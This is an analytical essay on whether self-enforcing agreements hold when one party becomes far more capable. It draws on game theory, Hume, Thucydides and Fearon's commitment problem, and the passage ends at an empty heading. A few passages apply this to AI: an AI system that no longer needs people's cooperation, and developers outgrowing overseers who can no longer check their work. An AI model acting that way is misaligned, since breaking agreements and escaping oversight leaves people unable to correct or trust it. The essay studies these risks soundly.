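# Do Cooperative Agreements Last When One Party Becomes Far More Capable?

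## What keeps an agreement in force when nobody can compel it

People, firms and states often agree to limit what they do on condition that others do the same. Courts or governments enforce many of these agreements, but not most treaties between great powers or the safety pledges that AI companies have made since 2023. Each party keeps an unenforced agreement for its own reasons, which depend partly on how the other party can help or harm it. Those reasons can change when one party becomes far more capable than the other, even if the agreement's wording stays the same.

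Suppose two firms that make batteries agree to test every new model for three months before selling it. Neither can afford a test laboratory alone, so they share one, and each is willing to wait because the other is waiting too. No law requires the tests. Years later, Firm A has grown enough to build its own laboratory and no longer needs Firm B. That growth alone does not determine whether A will keep the agreement. A could now skip the tests and sell three months earlier, but it would also lose little by continuing to test, because its batteries are too far ahead for B to catch up in three months.

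Here, an agreement means a shared understanding of what each party will do, whether or not a court would enforce it. A commitment is stronger, and one party can make it alone. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that. Everyday usage is looser, and much of what companies call a commitment is a public promise they remain free to revise.

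A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps, without an outside body to compel it, because keeping the agreement benefits it more than breaking it. In the strict version that Telser (1987) set out in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, the parties judge for themselves whether a violation has happened, and the injured party can respond only by ending the agreement. Telser opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so would harm him and his reasons for giving it have gone. A growing gap between the parties' capabilities can remove such reasons.

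### Five supports

Most lasting agreements stay in force for more than one reason. The simplest is that each party keeps getting something it could not get as easily alone. Two early economic models, Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) and Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), apply this idea to repeat customers. A firm that charges more than the competitive price stands to lose future profits if it cheats on quality. A capability gap weakens this reason to cooperate when it improves what the stronger party can get without the agreement, known as its outside option. Little changes if the stronger party has grown in ways unrelated to its need for the other. Growth can also make cooperation more valuable, since a firm that sells ten times as many batteries gains more from a good shared laboratory.

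The threat of retaliation also helps keep an agreement in force. Real parties can usually do more to each other than walk away, such as cutting prices, publishing embarrassing facts or going to war. A capability gap gives the stronger party less to fear from breaking the agreement and the weaker party more. But some harms do not shrink as the gap grows. For example, B can publish A's bad test results however large A becomes.

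An agreement can also rest on reputation, meaning what third parties infer from a party's past conduct about how it will treat them. Schelling pointed out that this works only if third parties can see both the promise and whether it was kept. A growing firm tends to acquire more partners, all of whom can see how it treats the old ones, which gives it more reason to keep its agreements. But if it outgrows the new partners too, it may no longer need anyone's trust.

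Many largely self-enforcing agreements also have a little outside enforcement, and people try to add more when the other supports fail. Schelling regarded a corporation's liability to lawsuits as an asset because lenders and customers can believe a firm they could sue. A gap in capability between the parties matters little as long as the enforcer remains stronger and better informed than both. Outside enforcement fails when one party grows strong enough to defy the enforcer, or so expert that the enforcer can no longer check what it does. Growth may also strengthen enforcement by drawing a regulator's attention to a firm it used to ignore.

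Finally, a party may keep its word because it thinks it should, or because it cares about the people a breach would hurt. Neither motive depends on the other side's strength, so a gap in capability may not weaken either one. A party with a long lead can even act on scruples that a party fighting for survival cannot. But after long dominance, the stronger side may stop thinking that it owes the weaker one anything.

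### Capability, power and independence

Capability is what a party can do, such as design batteries or send ships to sea. Power is what it can make another party do or accept, and independence is how well it can manage without that party. The three often rise together, but not always. If party A triples its engineering staff while party B owns the only test laboratory, A becomes more capable but still needs B as much as before. B therefore has leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to impose a cost it cares about.

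Schelling argued that money, intelligence and military strength are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining. A government too weak to collect its own taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not get. Small firms may leave the one large firm in their industry to bear the burden of setting prices. In both cases, though, each side still prefers some deal to none, and they are only bargaining over how to divide the gains. Weakness helps much less against a party that no longer wants a deal.

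### Breach, exit, renegotiation and quiet weakening

When Firm A no longer needs Firm B, the testing agreement can end or weaken in several ways. A can openly breach it by selling an untested model while still a party. A can leave lawfully by giving whatever notice the terms require. A can renegotiate, offering to stay if the test period falls to one month, and B accepts because one month of testing is better for B than none. Or the wording can quietly weaken, so that "three months of tests" becomes "appropriate tests" in the next edition and both firms still call themselves members.

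A count of violations would include only the untested battery, while a count of the years agreements last would treat the shortened test and the vaguer wording as successes. Unequal agreements could therefore be rarely broken even if the stronger party gets nearly everything it wants out of them. An exit is not always a failure either, since the agreement may have served its purpose.

Quiet weakening is the hardest of these to detect, for a reason Schelling gave in another context. Nobody can measure whether a country has kept a promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", so the parties may have to base their agreement on something they can observe, even if it is not quite what they care about. A revision that replaces a number with a judgement removes that observable measure. The weaker party may then suspect that the stronger one is doing less but be unable to point to a clause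 it has broken.

### Hobbes, Thucydides and Hume

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He granted that people will follow moral rules when they want to and can do so safely. But without a power to enforce the rules, nobody can count on others to follow them, and each person is justified in relying on his own strength. Hobbes argued that joining a small group gives little protection, because a slight addition to one side is enough to decide a fight between small groups, which invites attack. He also argued that an alliance against a common enemy lasts about as long as the enemy does. He concluded that people must hand their strength to one ruler or assembly able to keep them all in awe.

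Hobbes's argument for a common power starts from the claim, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, that nature has made people so nearly equal in body and mind that no one can claim much that others cannot claim too. A wide capability gap removes that equality. People have a reason to accept a common power when they are all vulnerable, but a party with nothing to fear from the rest lacks that reason, so a common power is hardest to establish in the cases that most need one.

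In 428 BC, envoys from Mytilene, still nominally a free ally of Athens, asked Sparta and its allies for help in leaving the Athenian alliance. According to Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (trans. Richard Crawley, 1914), they argued that an alliance is secure only if each party is "equally afraid of the other". Athens and its allies had first joined forces against Persia. As that war faded, the envoys said, Athens turned on its partners. It led the stronger ones against the weaker first, so that the strong would be left without allies. Mytilene had kept its freedom partly because its navy might join another power, and partly because a willing ally made Athenian campaigns look just. It did not expect either advantage to last. The envoys added that whichever side first hoped to escape punishment was certain to break faith.

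The weaker party therefore acted first. It faced what game theorists call a commitment problem. Athens could not credibly promise future restraint because it would later have both the power and the incentive to break that promise. The speech is a plea for military help, so its speakers had strong reason to portray an Athenian betrayal as inevitable. It is better evidence of how an ally reasons when it is losing relative power than of what Athens intended.

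The Melian dialogue, later in the same history, concerns an even wider gap in power. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. The Athenian envoys declined to discuss justice, which they said matters only when the two sides are evenly matched. Otherwise, they said, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians therefore argued from Athenian interests. They said that Athens might fall one day and want fair treatment, and that other neutral states would see what happened to Melos and turn hostile. They also expected Sparta to rescue them. The Athenians dismissed these arguments and said their subjects would see tolerating a neutral Melos as weakness. Melos surrendered after a siege, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

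Athens's treatment of Melos complicates the idea that reputation protects the weak. Athens cared a great deal about its reputation, but it wanted a reputation for strength among the subjects it ruled by fear. Athens and Melos had no agreement to break, so the episode cannot show that strong parties betray weak partners.

David Hume turned the same thought into a claim about duty in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He held that the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and lapse where conditions make them useless. He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". People would owe these creatures gentle treatment under "the laws of humanity", but not justice, and the creatures would hold their possessions only by permission.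 He thought this was plainly the human relation to animals. Europeans, he wrote, had been tempted to imagine the same relation to the peoples of the Americas and had abandoned humanity there along with justice, which is a reason not to rely on kindness as the only check.

*Hume on Resentment* (1980) reads Hume's condition as a limit on inequality that depends on whether a party can make others feel its resentment. On that reading, a much weaker party can still meet this condition if it can make others worse off. Hume also wrote that the rules of justice spread as separate societies begin to deal with one another for mutual convenience, so trade matters as well as strength. Philosophers still dispute the passage. *The Circumstances of Justice* (Hope 2010) defends Hume against the charge that he reduces justice to a bargain for mutual advantage, while *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances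 of Justice* (Andreou 2017) adds to the objections to treating rough equality of power as a condition of justice.

The most direct reply to Hume came from Thomas Reid, in *Morals* (1788). Reid objected that if the creatures have no rights because they cannot defend themselves, then right comes from power, as Hobbes held. Just treatment would be extremely useful to the creatures, and Hume could call it useless only by ignoring their interests. John Locke had already denied that promises need a common authority to be binding. In the *Second Treatise* he wrote that a bargain between "a Swiss and an Indian" in the American woods binds both men, because keeping faith belongs to people as people and not as members of a society.

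Reid and Locke may well be right about what the stronger party owes, but it may not honour that obligation. Hume admitted that he had little to say to a "sensible knave" who keeps his word except when breaking it is profitable, unless the knave's own heart rebelled against treachery. Reid answered that if this response is only a feeling, it gives no reason to a knave who lacks it. He believed that conscience gives everyone who is not greatly corrupted a real judgement that treachery is wrong. But an obligation restrains only those who recognise it and act on it, and a stronger party may fail to recognise it or choose to ignore it.

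### Three relationships

In AI, "the stronger party" can mean different things. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, covers dealings among states, AI laboratories, AI systems and the people who oversee them, and at least three of these relationships need separate treatment. Rival developers or rival states compete with each other, and one with a clear lead may lose less by restraint, as Firm A did. A developer does not compete with its overseer, which might be a regulator or an outside evaluator, but it may come to know more than the overseer can check, even while the overseer keeps its legal authority. People may be the weaker party in an agreement with an AI system even though they built it and, for a time, control its training and hardware. It is also unclear whether such a system would have interests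 that a bargain could serve. The agenda notes that a single dominant actor would, at first sight, make conflict less likely, though it doubts that the analysis is so simple. Less conflict would not mean that the dominant actor was keeping its promises, since weaker parties may stay quiet because they have no means of objecting.

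## Models of repeated dealings between unequal parties

Game theorists usually study choices like Firm A's through the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they play only once, both therefore cheat. If they expect to play again, each can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now, so a player can gain more by keeping a promise than by breaking it.

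### The condition for keeping a deal

Suppose each battery firm earns 3 in any year when both test their products. If only one firm tests, it earns 0 that year and the other earns 5. The firm that tested then never cooperates again, and each firm earns what it can without the agreement, which is 1 a year if the two firms are equal.

Whether a firm profits from cheating depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next year's profit relative to this year's. A firm with a δ of 0.8 values a profit of 1 next year at 0.8 now, and a profit of 3 every year forever, starting this year, at 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15.

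Let P stand for what Firm A earns in each year after the agreement breaks down. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A, while breaking it brings 5 this year and P in every later year. A therefore keeps the agreement only if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ 2/(5 − P).

For two equal firms, P is 1 and the cut-off is 0.5. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same cut-off. Below 0.5, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own) is for both players to cheat in every period. At 0.5, cooperating until somebody cheats also becomes an equilibrium.

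If A grows until it can earn 2 a year without B, the cut-off rises to 0.67. It reaches 0.91 when A can earn 2.8 alone, and 1 when A can earn 3. No party that discounts the future at all can meet a cut-off of 1. At that point A earns as much alone as it does inside the agreement, so if it cheats, it gains 2 extra this year and loses nothing later.

A chance that the relationship will end for unrelated reasons has the same effect as impatience. If the testing agreement has a one-in-ten chance of lapsing each year, even a firm that valued next year as highly as this one would act as if δ were 0.9. The firm would then keep the agreement at P = 2 but not at P = 2.8.

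While the terms stay fixed, even extreme patience from B does not help keep A in the agreement, because A's condition depends only on A's own discount factor and earnings. A's growth gives A less reason to keep the agreement, but it may make B's condition easier to meet. If competition from a larger A cuts what B could earn alone from 1 to 0, B's cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

B can do more by making a breach more expensive for A. Suppose A could earn 2.8 alone, but B would respond to a breach by publishing A's old test failures, which would cost A 1 a year in lost sales. A's outside option is still 2.8, but its disagreement point, which includes the harm B does, is only 1.8. This lowers the cut-off from 0.91 to 0.63.

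A must also believe that B would stop cooperating after a breach. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) model employment as a repeated game in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, and point out that both sides have a reason to forgive a breach because they can still gain from a new deal. B loses 2 a year by refusing to forgive. If B gave in after one year, A would gain 2 this year and lose at most 2 next year, so it would cheat if it discounted the future at all. A two-year refusal would deter A at P = 1 if A's δ were at least 0.62. At P = 2, the refusal would have to last three years and A's δ would have to be at least 0.81. Patience may help B keep up the refusal, but at P = 3 no refusal is long enough to deter A.

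Growth can also change C, the value of cooperation, and T, the value of a year of cheating. The cut-off is (T − C)/(T − P). A firm far ahead of its rival may gain little by rushing an untested battery to market. If T is 3.5 instead of 5, the cut-off at P = 2.8 falls from 0.91 to 0.71. Or growth may make the shared laboratory more useful, raising C to 4 and T to 6, which gives a cut-off of 0.63. Predicting whether A will keep its word therefore requires knowing how its growth changes its gains from cheating, from cooperating and from going alone.

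### Telser's rule and the folk theorem

In 1980, Telser stated the same comparison as a general rule that a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. He used this rule to find which sequences of prices keep a buyer and a seller trading, and when a group of sellers earns more by competing than by colluding.

In Telser's 1987 version, the injured party can respond only after it discovers the violation, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If B needs two years to notice that A has skipped the tests, A earns 5 twice and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 2/(5 − P). For equal firms, this raises the cut-off for δ from 0.5 to 0.71. An AI developer likewise gains more from cheating when its overseer takes longer to catch violations, even if it has no better alternative than before.

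The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, is a broader result. It relies on each player's reservation value, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player down. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in an endlessly repeated game between two players, any feasible outcome that gives both more than their reservation values can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In their proof, both players respond to a breach by holding each other's payoffs down as far as they can for a set number of periods, then return to cooperation. A player that doesn't do its part in the punishment is punished too, so neither has a reason to stop alone, although the two could still agree to end the punishment early.

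The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating in every period remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. The theorem also assumes a fixed game, and A's growth changes the game. As P rises, so does A's reservation value, which is the payoff it can secure alone. At P = 3, the equal split no longer gives A more than this value, so the theorem no longer covers that split, though it still covers some splits that favour A.

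The result also depends on the game having no known end. If both players know which period is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the start. Models of rising power cover a similar problem, in which one party can foresee outgrowing its partner. Fudenberg and Maskin found that a small chance of facing an "irrational" player can restore cooperation in long games with a fixed end. If A thinks B might punish a breach out of stubbornness, even against B's own interest, A may keep to the agreement.

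### Terms that shift instead of collapsing

The calculations above assume that A either accepts the original terms or breaks them. Parties can also change the terms. Economists have studied such changes using limited-commitment models, in which either side may leave whenever it would be better off doing so.

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, consider a firm and a worker who can each abandon their contract without penalty and trade at a market wage that moves at random. The worker wants steady pay and the firm does not mind fluctuations, so both gain if the firm smooths the worker's wage. In the best contract that both will keep, each period has a band of acceptable wages. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the band, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in. Suppose the wage is 100 and the worker's other job offers improve,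 so that this year's band runs from 110 to 130. The wage rises to 110. If next year's band is 90 to 120, the wage stays at 110, so a temporary improvement in the worker's outside option can have a lasting effect.

The firm makes no larger concession because the worker values steadiness, and any unnecessary change would reduce it. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, prove this rule for a more general model. They also prove that in some circumstances no terms would give both sides at least what they could get by leaving, so no band exists and the contract ends.

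*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) studies two people who share risk, with whoever has a good year giving something to the other. In one example, one person has an income of 1 and the other 0 each period, and each is equally likely to get the 1. Each person's satisfaction is the square root of what they consume, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. Sharing equally forever is worth 1.41 to each of them, but someone having a good year could get 1.5 by keeping everything and living on their own income from then on. Equal sharing therefore fails, even though the two people have the same prospects. It would hold if δ were at least 0.59.

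That paper also shows that any full-insurance deal both people prefer to going alone can be sustained if they are patient enough. But at any given level of patience, some deals that leave neither person worse off than going alone still fail, because one of them gains too little to keep to the deal in a good year. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, adds that sufficiently patient people end up sharing risk fully in the long run, while for less patient people the best sustainable arrangement always leaves some risk unshared.

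In these risk-sharing models, people give when they are rich because they are sure to be poor again. A lasting capability gap removes this motive, since the stronger party does not expect to need the same help. The stronger party then needs another reason to stay in the agreement, such as a larger share of the gains.

Suppose that the two battery firms both have a δ of 0.8, and that B may pay A at the end of each year in which both have kept the agreement. If A cheats, it earns 5 that year but loses the payment. The smallest payment that keeps A in the agreement is 0.8P − 2, or zero if that figure is negative. B will pay at most 1.2, because that leaves it with 1.8 a year, worth 9 in total, which is what it would get by cheating once for 5 and then earning 1 a year.

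| What A can earn alone (P) | Lowest δ that holds A to an equal split | Smallest payment that keeps A in, if δ = 0.8 | A's earnings each year | B's earnings each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 3.24 | 2.76 |
| 3 | None below 1 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 2.60 |
| 4 | None below 1 | 1.20 | 4.20 | 1.80 |
| 4.5 | None below 1 | No payment works | 4.50, without a deal | 1, without a deal |

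Renegotiation thus keeps the agreement going well after the equal split fails. B loses two-fifths of its original earnings, though neither firm breaks a promise. Above P = 4, no terms can sustain the agreement. At P = 4.5, the firms' combined earnings would still be higher with the agreement (6) than without it (5.5), but the extra 0.5 is too small to keep both of them from cheating. MacLeod and Malcomson found the same pattern in employment. A deal needs enough joint surplus over what the two sides could get separately, and if the surplus is large enough, some self-enforcing contract can support any division of it.

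If the terms can change, B's patience does help, because a more patient B can credibly promise larger payments. If B's δ were 0.95, it would pay up to 1.8 a year and could keep A in the agreement until P reached 4.75. But paying that much out of its own share would leave B only 1.2 a year, barely more than it could earn alone.

In the table, each rise in P is treated as permanent and unexpected. Parties who see a change coming may time rewards around it. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analyses a relationship in which one party can commit to the current agreement and the other can renege. In every efficient self-enforcing sequence, the terms eventually become the best available for the party that can renege, which gives that party a reason to honor the agreement in the meantime.

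Labour market data offer some support for these models. In their 2007 survey, Thomas and Worrall report considerable evidence for a version in which workers can leave but firms keep their promises. Because the party free to leave in that version is an individual employee, this evidence is a weak guide to what happens when the dominant side can leave.

### When third parties refuse to deal

If Firm A's dealings with other companies are worth 1 a year to it, and those companies would all stop dealing with A if it cheated B, the cut-off becomes 2/(6 − P). At P = 3, where A would otherwise always cheat, a δ of 0.67 is enough to keep A cooperating. Medieval merchant guilds organised boycotts of this kind.

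This protection works only if outsiders learn of the breach, which becomes less likely if the stronger party grows too expert for them to check. Outsiders must also agree on what happened, and exactly what they can see matters a good deal. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a large population of strangers who play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player sees a few of their partner's past actions towards other people, and a small fraction of players behave in a fixed way regardless of their interests. In some versions of the game, cooperation survives. Players cooperate when they see no past defections, sometimes defect when they see one, and defect when they see two or more.

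But if people gain more by cheating an honest partner than a dishonest one, cheating everybody is the only stable outcome, no matter how many past actions they see. A stranger then has the least reason to cheat those who most deserve it. The battery game is of this type, because a firm gains 2 by cheating a firm that tests (5 instead of 3) but only 1 by cheating a firm that also cheats (1 instead of 0).

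Heller and Mohlin also considered outsiders who can see that a past deal ended in conflict but not who caused it. Cooperation then survives only if the cheat's gain is less than half the victim's loss. Above that level, the punishment needed to deter cheats also falls on their innocent partners, who look equally guilty, and distrust spreads through the population. The battery game doesn't meet this condition either, since the cheat gains 2, which is more than half the victim's loss of 3. Outsiders do best if they see only how a person treated partners who cooperated, because punishing a cheat then doesn't count against the punisher. With that information, cooperation is possible in every version of the game.

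A wider capability gap can make it harder to tell who broke an agreement if the stronger party is better able to spread its own account of a dispute, or has enough influence to keep the agreement's wording vague. However, these results come from a model of a large anonymous population. A handful of AI developers who know one another can follow up a disputed breach in ways that strangers cannot.

Finally, the party tempted to cheat must still need the outsiders. Economists have debated this point about governments that borrow abroad. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, concluded that under fairly general conditions a small country's reputation for repayment cannot support lending to it, and that lenders need direct sanctions. Their argument assumes that a defaulting government can still save abroad at the market rate of return, so it can build up its own reserves for bad years and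 no longer needs new loans. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, replied that reputation can support large debts if defaulting also makes a government seem untrustworthy in its other relationships.

The two positions are compatible. Together they suggest that, as a gap grows, the stronger party has little to fear from partners whose contributions it can replace, but more to fear if distrust spreads to people whose help it cannot replace, such as skilled employees or equipment suppliers. Refusing to deal also hurts the refusers, perhaps most when the offender is the most capable partner available. Third parties may then condemn the breach but keep dealing with the offender.

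### Simulations in which others avoid the bully

*Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can contain a dominant individual just by choosing other partners. Its simulations used the hawk-dove game, in which two agents meet over a resource and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4. Two doves get 0.6 each. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one gets f and the other gets nothing. The simulations varied f from 0, where rank gives no advantage, to 1, where the higher-ranked hawk gets as much as it would against a dove.

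Each simulation had 20 agents and ran for a million rounds. In every round each agent visited one other agent, and over time the agents learned to repeat actions that had brought high payoffs. If rank matters little, they settle on a convention that avoids fights, such as letting the guest take the resource while the host gives way. Once f reaches 0.4, the top-ranked agent has no reason to follow the convention, because its payoff from fighting another hawk is at least as high as from giving way, and its payoff from fighting a dove is always higher. An agent that outranks only some of the others needs a larger prize before fighting is always worthwhile.

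The researchers ran three versions of the model.

| Partners | Ranks | The convention | The bullies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | Collapsed when f was near 0.7 | The top half of the ranking always fought and earned the most |
| Chosen | Fixed | Survived at every value of f | Lost their visitors but kept their rank |
| Chosen | Dependent on earnings | Survived | Lost their visitors, then their earnings and then their rank |

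When partners were assigned at random, nobody could avoid the bullies, and at high values of f the lower half of the population gave way to everyone. Ranking agents by their earnings would not have helped, since the bullies were already the richest. When agents could choose whom to visit, they stopped visiting bullies. Lower-ranked agents attracted more visitors and earned more than higher-ranked ones. At most about a fifth of the population became bullies. Choice worked even when agents learned about partners 100,000 times more slowly than they learned how to behave. But with fixed ranks, the isolated bullies could still win any fight.

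Bullies lost power only when rank depended on earnings. When an agent near the top began to fight its guests, they stopped coming, and its income and then its rank fell. It learned to give way again, attracted visitors, grew rich and rose back towards the top. Every agent passed through this cycle and spent about the same time at each rank, so long-term inequality disappeared. In a further test, Foley and colleagues changed the ranking rule so that agents gained no standing from giving way to a hawk. The convention still emerged, but the cycles stopped because peaceful agents could no longer gain enough standing to overtake anyone.

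These agents make no promises, so the convention that survives is a habit for avoiding fights rather than an agreement. The simulations are also of little use for judging how the size of a lead matters, because the higher-ranked agent wins the same prize whether it is one place ahead or nineteen. Foley and colleagues note that their bullies cannot put obstacles in other agents' way or change the rules of the game, though a dominant party might do both in practice.

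The three AI relationships also differ in how far parties can choose their partners and how far power depends on earnings. Customers and smaller developers may be able to avoid a leading developer that breaks its word, but a regulator cannot respond by overseeing a different company. Every agent in the model earns its living from dealing with the others, and a developer that needs its customers' money to buy computing power is in a similar position. But a developer that can fund its research from other sources, or an AI system that can get what it needs without people's cooperation, could lose every partner and still keep its lead.

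## Models of rising power and of technology races

In the battery examples, Firm A's growth came as a surprise. If both firms expect the growth, Firm B may act before Firm A has broken the agreement, as Mytilene did with Athens.

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines why two states would fight when both know that war is wasteful and that some peaceful settlement would leave each of them better off. One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The declining state may then do better to fight while its chances are still good, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if the declining state expects no attack and neither state misjudges the other's strength or intentions.

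### When acting first pays

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and both have a discount factor of δ. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, but from the next period on with probability only p − D. The winner takes the whole prize for good. War imposes a one-time loss of c on the declining state. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights.

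Once the rising state is stronger, it will offer only just enough to prevent a war. From then on, peace is worth the same to the declining state as a war at the worse odds, which is (p − D)/(1 − δ) − c. In the current period, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize. The most that the declining state can get by waiting is therefore

1 + δ[(p − D)/(1 − δ) − c].

Fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c. This is the larger amount when

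δD/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + (1 − δ)c.

The left side is what the declining state loses by letting its chances of winning get worse. The right side is what it gains by waiting one period. It could receive the whole prize this period instead of an expected share p, and it puts off the cost of war. Fearon reaches the same condition but writes it in terms of the rising state's chances of winning.

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 1, the declining state fights if it expects its chances to fall by more than about 0.056. For example, if its chances are about to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, fighting now is worth 5 to it and waiting is worth at most 4.6.

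Both states lose by fighting. If war also costs the rising state 1, the declining state ends up with 5 and the rising state with 3, although the prize is worth 10. Any permanent split that gave the declining state between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize would be better for both. But once the declining state's chance of winning a war has fallen to 0.5, the rising state can push that share down to 0.4, and both states know this in advance.

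*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead has the declining state make the offers, and war permanently destroys part of the prize rather than imposing a one-time loss. In the same example, if war destroys 10% of the prize, a fall of about 0.17 is needed to cause war. Almost all of the difference between the two models' thresholds comes from who makes the offers. If the rising state made them, a fall of 0.057 would be enough. A declining state that makes the offers keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, so it has less reason to fight.

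The table shows the smallest fall in the declining state's chances that leads to war, starting from p = 0.6.

| Discount factor (δ) | Rising state makes the offers; war costs its rival 1, once | Declining state makes the offers; war destroys 10% of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.12 |

Patience makes war more likely in these models, because a patient state cares more about the worse terms to come. In the repeated games of the previous section, it helped to keep agreements in force. In Fearon's version, a very patient state would fight over almost any decline it could foresee, since one-time damage from war is trivial next to an endless series of prizes. In Powell's version the damage is permanent, like the prizes, so the cut-off for fighting never drops below 0.11.

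Powell's more general rule is that bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising party could secure by force grows, within one period, by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. He finds the same pattern in models of coups, civil wars and democratic transitions.

The same reasoning applies to war and to any other step a party takes, at some loss to itself, to lock in terms before they get worse. For example, a regulator that expects to lose its ability to check a developer's work has reason to impose strict rules early. Between states, the step could be an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

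Fearon is cautious about how much the mechanism explains. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and he thinks this made them more willing to risk a war. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doubts that this fear alone caused the war. Researchers have since tested the idea statistically, and a later section covers their results.

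Fearon's paper also shows a limit of the repeated-game models, which is that threats to stop cooperating work only if the injured party will still be able to carry them out. He describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbours for many years does not help them, because the one who is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate.

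### What removes the problem

A slower shift in power can prevent war. In the example, the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.5. This leads to war if it happens in one period, but not if it happens in two steps of 0.05. With two steps, the rising state can keep the declining state from fighting by offering it 0.95 of the prize in the first period, 0.9 in the second, and 0.4 in every later period. The declining state ends up equally weak in both cases, but the slower shift gives the rising state time to compensate it.

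A large enough payment in advance would also prevent the war. With the one-step fall, the declining state would need 1.4 in the current period to do as well as it would by fighting, but the prize is worth only 1. The rising state would therefore have to hand over another 0.4 immediately. A promise to pay later would not help, because the rising state could break that promise too.

Fearon suggests that the rising state could instead give up some of its new strength. If it gave up half of its expected gain in the example, its rival's chances would fall by only 0.05, which is too little to justify a war. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack. This remedy requires the rising state to hand over or visibly limit a source of its power, which is easier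 with land or weapons than with skill at making discoveries.

The parties could also use a binding device, such as an outside enforcer that guaranteed the declining state more than half of the prize. The hardware guarantees that some researchers propose for AI (discussed in a later section) are meant to serve a similar purpose. Fearon points out that binding the declining state could also work. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would gain nothing by demanding them. But when the time came, the declining state would lose less by accepting them than by fighting, so its threat is no more believable than the rising state's promise.

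Powell also describes a cause of war that does not depend on a shift in power and that none of these remedies addresses. A state may be able to deter its rival forever and still prefer to fight, because staying armed costs more than a war would. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

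### Bargaining over power itself

One objection is that the two sides could bargain over the growth in power itself. If territory makes a state strong, they can divide the territory so that neither side's position collapses.

A 1996 paper by Fearon, which Powell describes, models bargaining over territory when a state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it already holds. If each extra piece of territory changes the odds only slightly, the two sides never fight. The state making the demands gains one piece, becomes a little stronger and asks for another, each time demanding the most its rival will accept rather than fight. The original terms therefore do not last, and the conceding state may give up far more than it would have agreed to at the start.

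War becomes possible again if a single concession sharply changes the odds of winning a war, as handing over a mountain pass might. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in those odds can cause a war if both sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on who makes the offers. If the state under pressure to concede makes them, and war destroys 10% of the prize, war occurs only if the probability of winning jumps by at least 0.11. Fearon's historical example is from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more.

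The objection is therefore strongest when the parties can divide the source of power into small pieces, none of which is decisive. It may apply to a gradual build-up of computing power, which the parties could limit a little at a time, but it would apply much less well to a sudden breakthrough that gave one side most of its advantage at once.

### Sharing technology to keep a rival out of the race

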